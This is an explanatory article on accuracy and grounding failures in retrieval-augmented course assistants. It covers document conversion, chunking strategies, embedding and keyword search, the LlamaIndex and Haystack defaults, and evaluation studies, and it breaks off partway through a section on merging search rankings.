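# Accuracy and Grounding Failures in Retrieval-Augmented Generation over Course and Institutional Documents

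## What is a retrieval pipeline, and when is its answer accurate or grounded?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of building question-answering software in which a search fetches passages from a collection of documents, called the corpus, and a language model writes an answer from them. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text, like the one behind ChatGPT. Universities use RAG for course assistants that answer from syllabuses and lecture notes, and other institutions use it to answer questions from their handbooks and regulations. The retrieval pipeline is the chain of programs that leads from the files to the finished answer.

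A language model without search answers from what it learned in training, which is stored in its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. People often call this the model's memory. It is a good source on general statistics, since thousands of textbooks and web pages explain what a median is, but a poor source on one course's late-homework rule. That rule may be behind a university login, or the teacher may have changed it after the developers collected their training data. Even if the training data includes the rule, it also includes many other syllabuses with different rules.

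Aalto University's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a teaching page for people who build such systems, explains that retrieval avoids this problem by giving the model the relevant text when a question is asked. When a rule changes, staff replace a file and process it again, without having to retrain the model. The answer can also cite its source passage, so the student can check the answer against it.

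### Preparing the documents

Much of the work happens before anyone asks anything. Builders call this part indexing.

The pipeline starts with a converter that extracts plain text from each file, since PDF textbooks, slide decks and web pages store text differently. A cleaner may then remove blank lines, extra spaces and headers that repeat on every page. Next, a splitter cuts the text into chunks, which the pipeline stores and searches as single units. Splitters usually measure chunks in words or in tokens, the units in which language models process text. An English token is about three quarters of a word on average. Neighbouring chunks can overlap, which makes it more likely that a sentence near the cut appears whole in at least one of them.

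A separate embedding model converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The model is trained to give texts with similar meanings lists that are close together. Chunk size is a compromise. According to LlamaIndex's *Basic Strategies*, a tuning guide for a popular open-source framework, small chunks have more precise embeddings, while large chunks have more general ones that can miss fine detail.

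The pipeline then stores each chunk with its embedding and metadata such as the file name or date. As alternatives to a dedicated vector database, the Aalto page mentions a JSON file for a small course example and the ordinary database PostgreSQL with an extension for comparing embeddings. The answer's citations later rely on the metadata. In Haystack, another open-source framework, made by the company deepset, the splitter attaches the identity of the source document and a page number to every chunk. According to deepset's *DocumentSplitter*, a chunk that runs over a page break carries the number of the page on which it begins, so a citation can be one page off even when the pipeline has worked correctly.

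### Answering a question

When a student types a question, the pipeline sends it through the same embedding model. It has to be the same one, because two models arrange their numbers in unrelated ways, and a builder who switches models must index the whole corpus again. The retriever, the component that ranks chunks against a question, then compares the question's list *q* with each chunk's list *c*. A common measure is cosine similarity:

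cos(q, c) = (q₁c₁ + q₂c₂ + … + qₙcₙ) / (|q| × |c|)

Here |q| and |c| are the lengths of the question and chunk embeddings, treated as arrows in space. Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers and that the question's were (0.8, 0.6). A chunk about late work at (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and a chunk about probability at (−0.6, 0.8) would score −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. All three arrows have length 1, so dividing by the lengths changes nothing. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation works the same way. The score reflects how alike two texts are, but it doesn't show whether the chunk contains the answer or is still in force.

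The retriever returns a fixed number of the highest-scoring chunks, the top-k. Some pipelines combine this ranking with a keyword search. Some also add a reranker, a slower model that reorders the retrieved chunks. A typical reranker is a cross-encoder, which takes the question and a chunk together as one input and scores the pair, whereas an embedding model has to compress each chunk into one list of numbers before anyone asks a question. The cross-encoder's scores are usually more accurate, but the model has to run once for every candidate, so it only scores a shortlist. The LlamaIndex guide's recipe fetches ten chunks and keeps the best three after reranking. The guide calls reranking "one of the highest-leverage knobs for RAG quality", but offers no measurements to support this.

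The pipeline then assembles the context, which is all the text it gives to the generator, the language model that writes the answer. The sample code on the Aalto page puts each chunk's identifier in brackets before its text, joins the chunks and adds the student's question. At the top, it instructs the model to answer only from the supplied context, to cite the identifiers it used, and to state when the documents do not contain enough information. Declining to answer for this reason is called abstention. Nothing else in the program enforces these instructions. The model also writes the citations, so a citation can name a real chunk that does not support the sentence before it.

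Each stage passes on less than it received. If the splitter cuts a rule in half, the retriever can at best find the halves. If the retriever ranks the right chunk third and the top-k is two, the generator never receives it. In an example on the Aalto page, a student asks about handing in work one day late, and the collection holds a penalty rule, a note on medical exemptions and a calendar with the deadline. The model has enough to answer if its context includes the rule and the calendar, but it may answer just as confidently from the calendar alone, so the page advises builders to check the retrieved chunks before blaming the prompt. The page lists possible failures across the whole pipeline: an incomplete collection, bad splitting, retrieval of the wrong text, weak instructions, and a model that ignores its context.

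### LlamaIndex and Haystack

A competent programmer can write all of this by hand, but frameworks save a lot of the work, and LlamaIndex supplies the whole chain. The starter program in LlamaIndex's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* takes five lines after the import to read the files in a folder, build the index, set up a query engine, ask the question and print the answer. It can be so short because LlamaIndex has a default for every choice the builder leaves open. LlamaIndex's *Configuring Settings* lists the main ones, including the language model, the embedding model, the splitter, the tokenizer (which counts tokens) and the room reserved for the reply. The builder should check the embedding model, because the default is still OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which LlamaIndex keeps for backwards compatibility although its own guide recommends newer models. The builder also decides whether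 to add a reranker or a keyword search, and whether to restrict the search by metadata. The retriever in LlamaIndex's *Vector* reference applies no metadata filter by default, so it searches everything in the index, including old documents.

Haystack leaves more of the assembly visible. It supplies components (converters, cleaners, splitters, embedders, retrievers, prompt builders), which the builder connects into one pipeline for indexing and another for queries. According to Real Python, a site for Python programmers, Haystack coordinates components but does not serve models or store data itself. The builder therefore needs an account with a model provider and a store such as Weaviate or Elasticsearch, although Haystack includes an in-memory store for prototypes. The builder is also responsible for choosing and connecting the right components. The sample indexing pipeline on deepset's splitter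 page converts, cleans, splits and writes documents but has no embedder. According to deepset's *InMemoryEmbeddingRetriever*, builders who want to search by embedding need to add an embedder to the indexing pipeline and a matching one to the query pipeline. Haystack also includes components for scoring retrieval and answers. Version 3.0 came out in July 2026, and deepset's current references cover later 3.x releases.

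The default settings determine how much of a corpus the generator receives. LlamaIndex's guide gives a default chunk size of 1,024 tokens with an overlap of 20, and both the guide and the FAQ give a default top-k of 2. But LlamaIndex's programming reference lists an overlap of 200 tokens for SentenceSplitter, which tries to keep sentences whole and is the splitter in most of LlamaIndex's examples. A builder who cares about the overlap can set it explicitly, as LlamaIndex's *Node Parser Usage Pattern* does with a chunk size of 1,024 and an overlap of 20.

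Haystack cuts documents into much smaller chunks and retrieves more of them. Its standard splitter makes 200-word chunks with no overlap, according to deepset's *PreProcessors* (version 3.5 reference). A convenience component that bundles the splitter with the cleaner uses 250 words. The in-memory embedding retriever returns up to 10 chunks, according to deepset's *Retrievers* (version 3.4 reference).

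| | LlamaIndex | Haystack |
|---|---|---|
| Default chunk size | 1,024 tokens | 200 words |
| Default overlap | 20 tokens in the guide, 200 in the reference | 0 |
| Default top-k | 2 | 10 |
| Most text that reaches the generator | 2,048 tokens | 2,000 words, about 2,700 tokens |

The two sets of defaults differ, but both give the generator roughly the same amount of text, about four or five pages of a book. This is small compared with what current models accept. It probably dates from a time when a model's input and output together had to fit into 4,096 tokens, the window size that LlamaIndex's settings page still uses as an example. Four chunks of 1,024 tokens would have filled that window, leaving no room for a question or a reply.

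Builders often change the chunk size or the top-k without adjusting the other. According to LlamaIndex's guide, the top-k should probably go up if the chunks get smaller. Its example halves the chunk size to 512 tokens and doubles the top-k to 4, so the total stays at 2,048 tokens.

### A statistics course as an example

Suppose a university gives the assistant for its introductory statistics course everything the teacher has: a textbook of 260,000 tokens, transcripts of 24 lectures totaling 210,000, slides totaling 24,000, and the 2025 and 2026 syllabuses at 3,000 each. The corpus totals 500,000 tokens. Nobody removed the 2025 syllabus when the 2026 one was added.

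LlamaIndex's default chunk size splits this corpus into about 500 chunks with an overlap of 20 tokens, or about 600 with an overlap of 200. For each question, the generator receives two chunks, which contain at most 2,048 tokens of course material, or about 0.4% of the corpus. Haystack's defaults would produce about 1,900 chunks and pass ten to the generator, or about 0.5% of the corpus.

Whether 0.4% of the corpus is enough depends on the question. The rule on late homework takes up one sentence in one chunk of a syllabus, so 0.4% is enough if it includes that chunk. A student who asks how the treatment of confidence intervals changes between the third week and the ninth needs text from several lectures, which two chunks are unlikely to hold. In both cases, the retriever has to discard more than 99% of the material based on a similarity score.

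The 2025 and 2026 syllabuses are nearly identical, but the late penalty is 10% a day in 2025 and 5% a day in 2026. In the autumn of 2026, a student asks the assistant, "How much do I lose if I hand in my homework one day late?" The right answer is 5%.

### Accurate answers and grounded answers

Accuracy and grounding are separate qualities of an assistant's answer. An answer is accurate if it is correct for the question as asked, judged against the world or the institution's current rules. It is grounded if the passages supplied to the generator support every claim in it. A reviewer must know the rule in force to check accuracy, but needs only the answer and the passages to check grounding.

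Neither property implies the other, and the student's question can produce all four combinations.

| Passage that reached the generator | Answer | Accurate? | Grounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late-work rule from the 2026 syllabus | "You lose 5%." | Yes | Yes |
| Late-work rule from the 2025 syllabus | "You lose 10%." | No | Yes |
| Slide with the homework deadline | "You lose 5%." | Yes | No |
| Slide with the homework deadline | "You lose 20%." | No | No |

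When the generator receives the 2026 rule and repeats it, the answer is correct, and the student can follow the citation to the sentence that states the rule.

The answer from the 2025 syllabus is the awkward one. The model has done its part perfectly: it read the passage, reported it faithfully and could cite the document and the page. A student who follows the citation will find a genuine syllabus from the right course with "10%" in it. The answer would even have been accurate a year earlier, and it still would be for a student who asked about last year's rule. Its grounding has not changed in the meantime, since grounding depends only on the passages and the answer. A better prompt or a more careful generator will not repair this, because the fault lies in the corpus, or in a search with no filter for the year. (If both syllabuses reach the generator, it has conflicting instructions to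 sort out, which is a problem of its own.)

In the third case, the search returned only a slide with the deadline, and the model wrote "5%" anyway. Perhaps 5% a day is a common rule in the syllabuses it was trained on, or perhaps its training data included an earlier copy of this course's web page. The student gets the correct figure, but the model would have written the same one if the teacher had kept the old penalty, and it will probably keep writing it if the teacher changes the rule again next year. Because the reply is worded identically to the fully correct answer, a log has to store the retrieved chunks as well as the questions and answers to be of much use for finding such cases.

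Of the four answers, people most readily call the unsupported 20% a hallucination, a loose word for fabricated or unsupported content. The correct guess of 5% was just as unsupported, though few users would complain about it. The answer from the old syllabus was wrong, but the model didn't fabricate it. Because "hallucination" doesn't distinguish between these failures, it helps to state whether an answer was inaccurate, ungrounded or both.

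An answer is grounded only if the retrieved passages support every claim in it. Suppose the assistant replies that the student loses 5% and adds that a doctor's note cancels the penalty. If only the first claim appears in the 2026 rule, the answer is ungrounded, even if the university does accept doctors' notes. Longer answers contain more claims, so they are more likely to include one that the passages do not support.

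Evaluation software usually calls grounding "faithfulness". According to the overview of Haystack's evaluators in deepset's *Evaluation*, the faithfulness evaluator doesn't need a reference answer, meaning a correct answer that a person has written or approved, but the evaluator that checks for an exact match with the right answer does. Because it needs no reference answer, a faithfulness check takes much less work to run at scale, but it would also pass the answer from the 2025 syllabus.

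How strictly a builder should require grounding seems to depend on the question being asked. The Aalto page suggests a prompt template that forbids the model to rely on outside knowledge. This seems plainly right for questions about course rules, since the model's memory of one syllabus among thousands is close to worthless and a wrong figure hurts the student. The case is weaker for questions about statistics. If a student asks what a median is and the search returns the wrong chunks, the model could still explain it well from memory, but a strict rule would make it decline. However, a model that may use its memory for medians has to distinguish questions about medians from questions about this teacher's rules, which is not always easy.

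### When the teacher's convention differs from the textbook's

Many quantities in statistics have more than one definition, and the best known is the sample variance, which measures how widely a set of numbers spreads. To calculate it, one squares each number's distance from the mean and adds up the squares. Most textbooks then divide by *n* − 1, where *n* is how many numbers there are, because dividing by *n* tends to underestimate the spread of the population the sample came from. Some teachers divide by *n* in introductory courses because the result is easier to explain as an average.

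Suppose the teacher of the invented course announces in the third lecture that the sample variance divides by *n* in this course. The textbook, like most, divides by *n* − 1. A student working on the homework asks the assistant for the sample variance of 2, 4 and 6. The mean is 4, and the squared distances from it are 4, 0 and 4, which add up to 8. The textbook's formula gives 8 / 2 = 4, but the homework is marked using the teacher's formula, which gives 8 / 3, or about 2.67.

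An answer of 4 is correct by general usage, would match the model's memory, and is grounded if the textbook chunk reached the generator. These are usually signs of a good answer, but 4 is wrong for this student's homework. Accuracy is defined relative to the question as asked, and a homework question in this course assumes the course's convention even though the student never mentions it. If the same student later asked why the statistics program R gives 4 for the same three numbers, the accurate explanation would be that R divides by *n* − 1.

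The best answer for students probably gives both figures and names the one the course uses, since students will meet the usual formula in their next course and an assistant arguably should not teach a local convention as if it were the truth. The pipeline can write that answer only if it fetches both the lecture transcript and the textbook page, which may well use different words. The convention also complicates testing the assistant. A statistician from outside the course who writes the reference answers will put down 4, and will mark the assistant wrong whenever it follows the teacher.

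A convention is different from a mistake. If the teacher misspeaks in the fifth lecture and describes the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true, an answer that repeats this from the transcript will be grounded but inaccurate, both inside and outside the course. The teacher was free to choose a divisor but got the p-value wrong. In the transcript, both remarks look like a teacher explaining a term differently from the textbook, and the pipeline has no label to distinguish them unless someone on the course staff adds one.

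## How is the answer lost when documents are prepared?

The converter handles each file first, and every later stage works from the text it produces. If the converter drops or scrambles a rule, later stages have no other copy to check against, and the pipeline usually finishes without an error message. The splitter can then damage correctly converted text by cutting it in the wrong place.

### Turning files into text

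A PDF records where each character goes on the page, but often nothing about paragraphs, columns or reading order, so the converter has to work these out. In a two-column textbook, a plain extractor may read straight across both columns: "The median is the middle The mean adds up all values value of a sorted list. and divides by their number." A scanned page is an image with no character data, so a plain extractor returns nothing for it. If one chapter of the statistics textbook were a scan, indexing would finish normally, but the assistant would lack that chapter. Optical character recognition (OCR) can read the letters from the image, but it can also turn a 5 into a 6, and nothing in the resulting text shows the mistake.

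Formulas lose their layout. The textbook prints the sample variance with a fraction bar and a large summation sign running from *i* = 1 to *n*:

s² = 1/(n − 1) × Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

A plain extractor typically outputs something like this:

`s2 = 1 n − 1 n X i=1 (xi − x̄)2`

The fraction bar is a drawn line, not a character, so it disappears, and "1 n − 1" could now mean 1/(n − 1) or 1/n − 1. The exponents have become ordinary 2s. The X is the summation sign, which the standard fonts of the typesetting program LaTeX store in the position of the letter X. A strong language model will probably still recognise the formula, because it appeared thousands of times in the training data. But reconstructing a formula from memory works worst where the course departs from common usage. If the teacher's slide divides by *n*, the formula is extracted as `s2 = 1 n n X i=1 (xi − x̄)2`, and a model that reconstructs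 it from memory may well replace the *n* with *n* − 1.

With tables, memory is no help at all. Suppose the 2026 syllabus contains this one, where the resit cap is the highest mark a student can get at a second attempt:

| | Weight | Minimum mark | Resit cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework | 30% | | |
| Project | 25% | | 50% |
| Exam | 45% | 40% | 60% |

A plain extractor that reads row by row outputs:

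`Weight Minimum mark Resit cap Homework 30% Project 25% 50% Exam 45% 40% 60%`

The project has no minimum mark, but a student who asks what mark it needs will probably be told 50%. The table showed that there was no minimum only by leaving a cell empty, and the extractor output nothing for that cell. The embedding model, the reranker and the generator all receive the same extracted line, so none of them has the information needed to correct the error. A reviewer who checks grounding against the extracted passage might also accept the answer, since 50% is a reasonable reading of that passage.

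This error has to be fixed earlier, in the choice of converter. Markdown, a plain-text format with symbols for headings and table cells, can preserve the empty cell if the converter recognises the table. The pipeline in *Multi-sourced AI Tutor for Non-Native English Speaker Students* (2026) converts slides and PDFs to Markdown and programming notebooks to scripts, with a separate tool for each format. Course staff can also catch this sort of error by reading the extracted text of the syllabus, which takes a few minutes.

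### Slides and lecture recordings

The meaning of some slides depends on a drawing. *From Slides to Chatbots* (Dinh, Schumacher and Niehues, 2025) gives an example from a course on human–computer interaction at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The slide contains the terms "usability" and "user experience" and three periods: before use, during or shortly after use, and after use. Arrows show that usability concerns only the middle period, while user experience covers all three. Text extraction keeps the labels but loses the arrows. A model that was given the slide's text and asked for the difference wrote about ease of use and overall satisfaction, and got half marks. When given an image of the slide instead, it described the periods correctly and got full marks.

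They also ran this comparison on 154 questions from real computer science exams, using the courses' slides and lecture transcripts. The retriever always searched text and returned four chunks, but in the image version the generator received pictures of the retrieved slides. As an alternative to retrieval, they tried further pre-training, which continues a model's training on the course text so that its parameters store the content. A language model marked the answers, after a check showed that its marks correlated at 0.84 with those of human experts. The scores are averages out of 60.

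| What the researchers tested | No course material | Retrieved slide text | The alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides as images (one model, Qwen2-VL) | 38.1 | 40.9 | 42.5 |
| Raw transcripts (four models, no database exams) | 41.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Polished transcripts (same models and exams) | 41.7 | 43.2 | 39.6 |
| Further pre-training (one small model, Llama 3.1 8B) | 31.2 | 32.0 | 28.9 |

Most of these differences are small enough to be partly chance, and they don't hold for every exam. Images did worse than text on the algorithms and deep learning exams, for example. The clearest gain was in human–computer interaction, where slide text raised the four models' average from 41.9 to 48.0. The models date from 2024. The prompt let them ignore the course material if it was unhelpful, so the scores measure accuracy but not grounding. Further pre-training did worse than no course material,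 probably because the model lost part of what it had learned earlier. Dinh and colleagues tried it only on their smallest model, so a larger one might do better.

Surprisingly, retrieving from the transcripts lowered the average, even though they contained 3.3 million tokens, about 16 times as many as the slides. Dinh and colleagues suggest that speech is wordy and loosely organised, which may distract the model. The transcripts also needed a lot of cleaning. The speech recognition program had inserted sentences that nobody spoke, which the researchers removed by hand. They then used a language model to polish the text and had to remove irrelevant sentences that it had added. A course that indexes automatic transcripts without such checks may have invented sentences in its corpus, and an answer that repeats one of them will count as grounded.

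Polishing can also delete too much. In the Karlsruhe study, the model was instructed to cut organisational remarks, including those about homework and exams. That makes sense for a test on computer science exam questions. In the invented statistics course, it could remove what may be the most useful sentence in the lecture, the teacher's remark that homework answers should divide by *n*.

A pipeline whose generator accepts only text can use written descriptions in place of pictures. *Small Language Models for Curriculum-based Guidance* (2025) describes an assistant for a course on linear algebra, statistics and data science, with a corpus of 726 slides and some other reading. Its pipeline replaces each image in the slide text with a description. The retriever can search these descriptions too, whereas the retriever in the Karlsruhe image version could not find a slide by anything that appeared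 only in its drawing.

### Where the cut falls

Even when text is extracted perfectly, splitting it into chunks can lose the answer. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) give examples from their own pipeline in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*. In one, the sentence that introduced a travel company's online booking platform fell just outside the retrieved chunk, which began with "the launch of this user-friendly platform". Asked what platform the company had introduced, the assistant replied that the text did not specify it. Chunks can also be too large. A question about a cleaning company's system for safeguarding its assets had no answer in the documents, but the retrieved chunks contained so much other material that the generator offered the company's risk management plans instead of declining to answer.

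LlamaIndex's default chunk size of 1,024 tokens splits a 3,000-token syllabus into about three chunks, so the sentence on late homework shares a chunk, and therefore an embedding, with the reading list and the office hours. Chunks can also be too short. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) found that retrieval quality collapsed for all six models tested when chunks fell below 16 tokens, but every model reached at least 95% of its best score by 32 tokens. Slides in the Karlsruhe corpus average about 50 tokens, so one with a title and a diagram could easily have fewer than 16. Even a chunk long enough to be retrieved may not contain enough information to answer the question.

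Size aside, a cut can separate a name from the text that depends on it. Suppose the statistics textbook contains these two sentences, and the splitter cuts between them:

> The paired t-test compares two measurements of the same people, such as their scores before and after a course. This test assumes that the differences between the measurements are roughly normally distributed.

Suppose a textbook defines the paired t-test in one sentence and states its assumption in the next, and the two sentences are split into separate chunks. The second chunk refers to the test only as "this test". A few pages later, another chunk explains that the two-sample t-test assumes independent groups. If a student asks, "What does the paired t-test assume?", that later chunk contains nearly every word of the question. With a top-k of 2, the generator may well receive the definition of the paired test and the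 assumption of the two-sample test, and answer that the paired t-test assumes independent groups. This is wrong because the paired test is for measurements that belong together in pairs.

Leung and colleagues recommend a small overlap for such cases. An overlap of 20 tokens copies about 15 words into the next chunk, but here the name of the test is 17 words before the cut. An overlap of 200 tokens would include it. However, overlap uses up room in the context because the same sentences can be retrieved twice. *Chunk Recomputation under Real Document Revisions* (2026) measured how much of the evidence for each question different chunkers retrieved under a fixed budget of text. Compared with no overlap, an overlap of 64 tokens lowered this share by 3.9 percentage points in English and made no difference in Chinese.

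Another repair searches small chunks but gives the generator the larger passage around each one. In the t-test example, the search would find the first sentence and pass on both. Afzal, Vladika and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing a Retrieval Augmented Generation using Large Language Model*, tried this on web pages about degree programmes at a German technical university, with chunks of 300 characters inside passages of 1,500. The hit rate was always within 2.5 points of that of a pipeline that mixed keyword and embedding search. But the hit rate measures only whether the pipeline found the right topic, so it probably wouldn't reflect the main benefit, a more complete passage.

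### Four ways to split

Fixed-length splitting cuts the text after a set number of tokens or words, and sentence-based splitting moves the cut to the end of a sentence. Structure-based splitting follows the author's paragraphs or headings. Semantic chunking embeds the sentences and starts a new chunk where neighbouring sentences differ most in meaning. A variant that needs more computation has a language model read the text and choose the cuts.

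In *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on two tasks, finding the right document in a collection and finding the right passage in a single book. The second task used 3,000 questions about 100 literary classics. The table gives the results for one of the four embedding models they tested. Higher scores are better, but the two columns use different scales.

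| Where the splitter cuts | Right document in a collection | Right passage in one book |
|---|---|---|
| Every 256 tokens | 0.485 | 0.435 |
| After every five sentences | 0.472 | 0.388 |
| Between paragraphs | 0.495 | 0.457 |
| Where the meaning shifts | 0.473 | 0.411 |
| Where a language model sees a new topic | 0.469 | 0.564 |

The simple methods do best at finding the right document, which is what many benchmarks measure. But the textbook makes up more than half of the statistics corpus, so knowing that the answer is in the textbook helps a course assistant little, and the second column seems the better guide. There the language model's cuts do best, although Zhou and colleagues also found that larger chunks tend to score higher in this test, which counts any overlap with the right paragraph as a success. These results also come from novels, which are not much like a statistics textbook.

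Meaning-based splitting has the weakest case. *Is Semantic Chunking Worth the Computational Cost?* (Qu, Tu and Bao, 2025) compares it with fixed-length splitting on ten sets of documents. Meaning-based splitting had a large advantage on some of them, scoring 64 against 44 on one set. But the researchers had made those documents by joining short, unrelated texts, so the topic changed abruptly at every join. On the four sets of ordinary documents, fixed-length splitting won every time, by one to four points. In a separate test on finding the sentences that contain the evidence, the methods were less than two points apart, and the quality of the final answers was almost identical. Qu and colleagues conclude that the gains don't justify the extra computation. A textbook chapter that stays on its subject is much more like the ordinary documents. A rambling lecture might be closer to the joined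 ones, but the researchers did not test transcripts.

Later work supports this. *When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on collections of up to six million documents. Meaning-based splitting scored below plain fixed-length splitting in all twelve combinations of embedding model and collection that the paper tabulates. It can also produce a very large number of chunks. *Evaluating Chunking Strategies For Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Oil and Gas Enterprise Documents* (2026) reports that it produced 10,685 chunks from one set of documents, while structure-based splitting produced 911.

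Structure-based splitting has better support, but the size of its advantage depends heavily on the comparison. *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity* (Shaukat, Adnan and Kuhn, 2026) tested 36 methods in six subjects. Groups of two paragraphs came first overall and in mathematics, with a ranking score of 0.459 on a scale from 0 to 1, while fixed-length splitting scored 0.244. But the fixed-length chunks were only 100 characters long, about one sentence. A language model judged whether each chunk supported the full reference answer, and a single sentence rarely can, so the result mostly shows that very short chunks perform poorly.

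Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026), in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, removed this problem by giving fixed-length and structure-based chunks the same average length, about 250 tokens. They put the chapter and section headings before each structure-based chunk. Since any added text changes an embedding, they also ran a placebo in which the chunks received headings from other documents. Real headings beat the placebo by 0.010 on Wikipedia articles and 0.016 on research papers, again on a scale from 0 to 1. Structure-based chunks with headings beat fixed-length chunks with summaries written by a language model by 0.022 on the Wikipedia articles and 0.012 on the papers. These gains are small but consistent. Most of the improvement over plain fixed-length chunks came from where the splitter cut the text, not from the headings.

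For the t-test example, a heading such as "Tests for means > The paired t-test" would restore the missing name while adding only a few tokens. This seems the best trade-off for a textbook or a syllabus. Caspari and colleagues likewise found that adding the document's title to each chunk added little overhead and performed well in most settings. Transcripts have no headings, but a language model could generate them. Kuehlkamp and colleagues found that headings and sections generated by a mid-sized model worked as well as the original ones on research papers, though slightly worse on Wikipedia.

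Another method is to embed the whole document first and split it into chunks afterwards, so that the embedding of "this test assumes" reflects the sentence before it. Zhou and colleagues found that this generally helped to retrieve the right document but made retrieval within a single book worse, with average losses from 4% to 53% depending on the embedding model. They suggest that the chunks of one book all come to resemble the book as a whole, which makes them harder to tell apart. That would be a serious drawback in a corpus dominated by one textbook.

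Processing time matters less for a course than these studies suggest. *Chunking Methods on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that some elaborate splitters ran for more than 48 hours on its datasets, and Zhou and colleagues measured about one document per second for language-model splitting, compared with 1,854 for splitting by paragraph. That is a good reason to avoid these methods for a library of millions of documents. But a course has one textbook, a few dozen other files and a summer to index them, so a teacher could try language-model splitting on the textbook and compare the answers.

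### When the course never states the definition

No converter or splitter can recover an answer that the documents don't contain. Short courses often use a term without defining it because the teacher explains it in class or assumes that students know it. In *Improving AI assistants embedded in short e-learning courses with limited textual content*, Marciniak, Kubis and colleagues (2025) studied a three- to four-hour online introduction to machine learning at a university in Poznań, Poland. They didn't want to lengthen the course, so they left it unchanged and added Wikipedia articles that define its key concepts to the assistant's corpus.

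Fourteen students who had taken the course wrote 94 questions, and two instructors and a student judged the answers. The share of adequate answers rose from 47% to 53% with the added definitions, and to 55% with a reranker as well. The gain from definitions alone is only five or six answers. The judges also agreed only slightly more often than chance (Fleiss' kappa was 0.14 for the original system and 0.26 for the extended one, where 1 is perfect agreement). So the study suggests that definitions help, but it can't show by how much. Some of the disagreement is understandable. When a student asked what an edge case is and the assistant replied that its documents didn't cover it, the reply was judged "not adequate", although it was true.

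The method takes little work, and it also suits courses with splitting problems, because each entry in a list of definitions names its own term and still makes sense when the retriever returns it alone. But Wikipedia is a risky source for a course with its own conventions. Its article on variance would add the usual *n* − 1 to the statistics corpus, giving the assistant one more passage that contradicts the teacher. The teacher could avoid this by writing a page of definitions with the course's own formula for the sample variance, which would probably take an afternoon.

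## Why does the search miss passages that are in the corpus?

A chunk can be complete and well cut and still rank too low to reach the generator. The usual measure of this problem is recall at k, the share of the relevant chunks that appear among the first k results. If a question has one relevant chunk and the retriever ranks it third, recall is 0 at k = 2 and 1 at k = 10.

### Close in topic, but without the answer

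Cosine similarity compares the directions of two embeddings, and each chunk has only one direction, however many subjects it covers. In the earlier example with two-number embeddings, the question about late homework was at (0.8, 0.6). Suppose that the sentence with the penalty, embedded alone, would land on the same spot and score 1. In the syllabus it shares a chunk with the reading list, which alone would be at (−0.6, 0.8). If both parts have equal weight and the model averages them, the chunk's embedding is (0.1, 0.7), which has a length of 0.707, and its score is

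(0.8 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.7) / 0.707 ≈ 0.71

A slide that only reminds students to hand in their homework on time has the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and scores 0.96, so it outranks the rule even though it contains no percentage. Real embedding models are subtler than this, but many embed a text by averaging one vector per token.

The problem can be measured cleanly in code search, because a program either works or doesn't. In *ExecRetrieval* (2026), the best embedding model ranked a working program first for only 33% of 939 queries, but always had one in its top ten, so its failures were in ranking. If the same pattern holds for course documents, LlamaIndex's default top-k of 2 is much more likely to miss the right passage than Haystack's 10.

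A search can also miss an answer that a length limit cut off before the text was embedded. *The Fusion Tax* (Chauhan and Agarwal, 2026) compared search methods using five open embedding models and cut off every document at 512 tokens. A pipeline that did the same to LlamaIndex's default chunks of 1,024 tokens would embed only the first half of each. LlamaIndex's default embedding model accepts longer texts, so the problem would appear only if a builder switched to a model with a lower limit without reducing the chunk size.

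### Students' words and the textbook's

Students often don't know the textbook's terms. One might ask, "Does it matter if one group is way more spread out than the other?", while the textbook states that the two-sample t-test assumes homoscedasticity. The two sentences share no informative word, but embedding search is designed to connect them. Embedding search is weaker when the exact name matters. For example, the embedding of "exercise 7.12" probably lies very close to those of exercises 7.11 and 7.13.

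Keyword search has the opposite strengths. Its standard formula is BM25, which Lian (2025), in *Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge*, sets out in a description of a course assistant that combines it with embedding search. A chunk's score is a sum over the words *w* of the question:

score = Σ IDF(w) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / Lₐᵥ))

Here *f* is how often the word occurs in the chunk, *L* is the chunk's length and Lₐᵥ the average length. The constants k₁ and b are typically 1.5 and 0.75. IDF gives rare words more weight:

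IDF(w) = ln((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) + 1)

where *N* is the number of chunks and *n* the number that contain the word. If 200 of the statistics corpus's 500 chunks contain "test", the word's weight is 0.92. If only three contain "Levene", the name of a test for equal variances, its weight is 4.96. Repetition helps less and less: in a chunk of average length, ten occurrences count only 2.17 times as much as one. A chunk that uses a synonym instead scores nothing for that word.

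Hybrid search runs both methods and merges their rankings. *From BM25 to Corrective RAG* (Akarsu, Karaman and Mierbach, 2026) tested it, along with several other repairs, on 23,088 questions about 7,318 financial documents that mix text and tables. The documents were left whole, at about 920 tokens each, and every question had one right document.

| Search method | Right document among the first five |
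|---|---|
| Embedding search | 58.7% |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 64.4% |
| Both, merged | 69.5% |
| Both, merged, then reranked | 81.6% |
| Embedding search with an invented answer | 54.4% |
| Embedding search with four wordings of the question | 64.0% |
| Merged search with automatic correction | 65.8% |

Keyword search probably did so well because a language model had rewritten the questions to include details such as the company's name and the year. Students' questions are vaguer, so the study probably understates how often wording would make their searches fail. GPT-5.4 sorted a sample of 100 failed searches from the study by cause, and attributed 5 to mismatched vocabulary and 73 to tables, whose cells don't embed well as running text. When a course's grading rules are in a table, searches for them will probably have some of the same trouble.

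### What merging costs

The most common way to merge two rankings is reciprocal rank fusion, which gives a chunk 1 / (60 + rank) points from each list and adds them up. Suppose a student asks about exercise 7.12. Keyword search ranks the right chunk first, but embedding search ranks it 40th, so it gets 1/61 + 1/100 = 0.0264. A chunk about similar exercises that is tenth on both lists gets 2/70 = 0.0286 and ranks above it. With a top-k of 2, two such chunks are enough to keep the right one out of the results.

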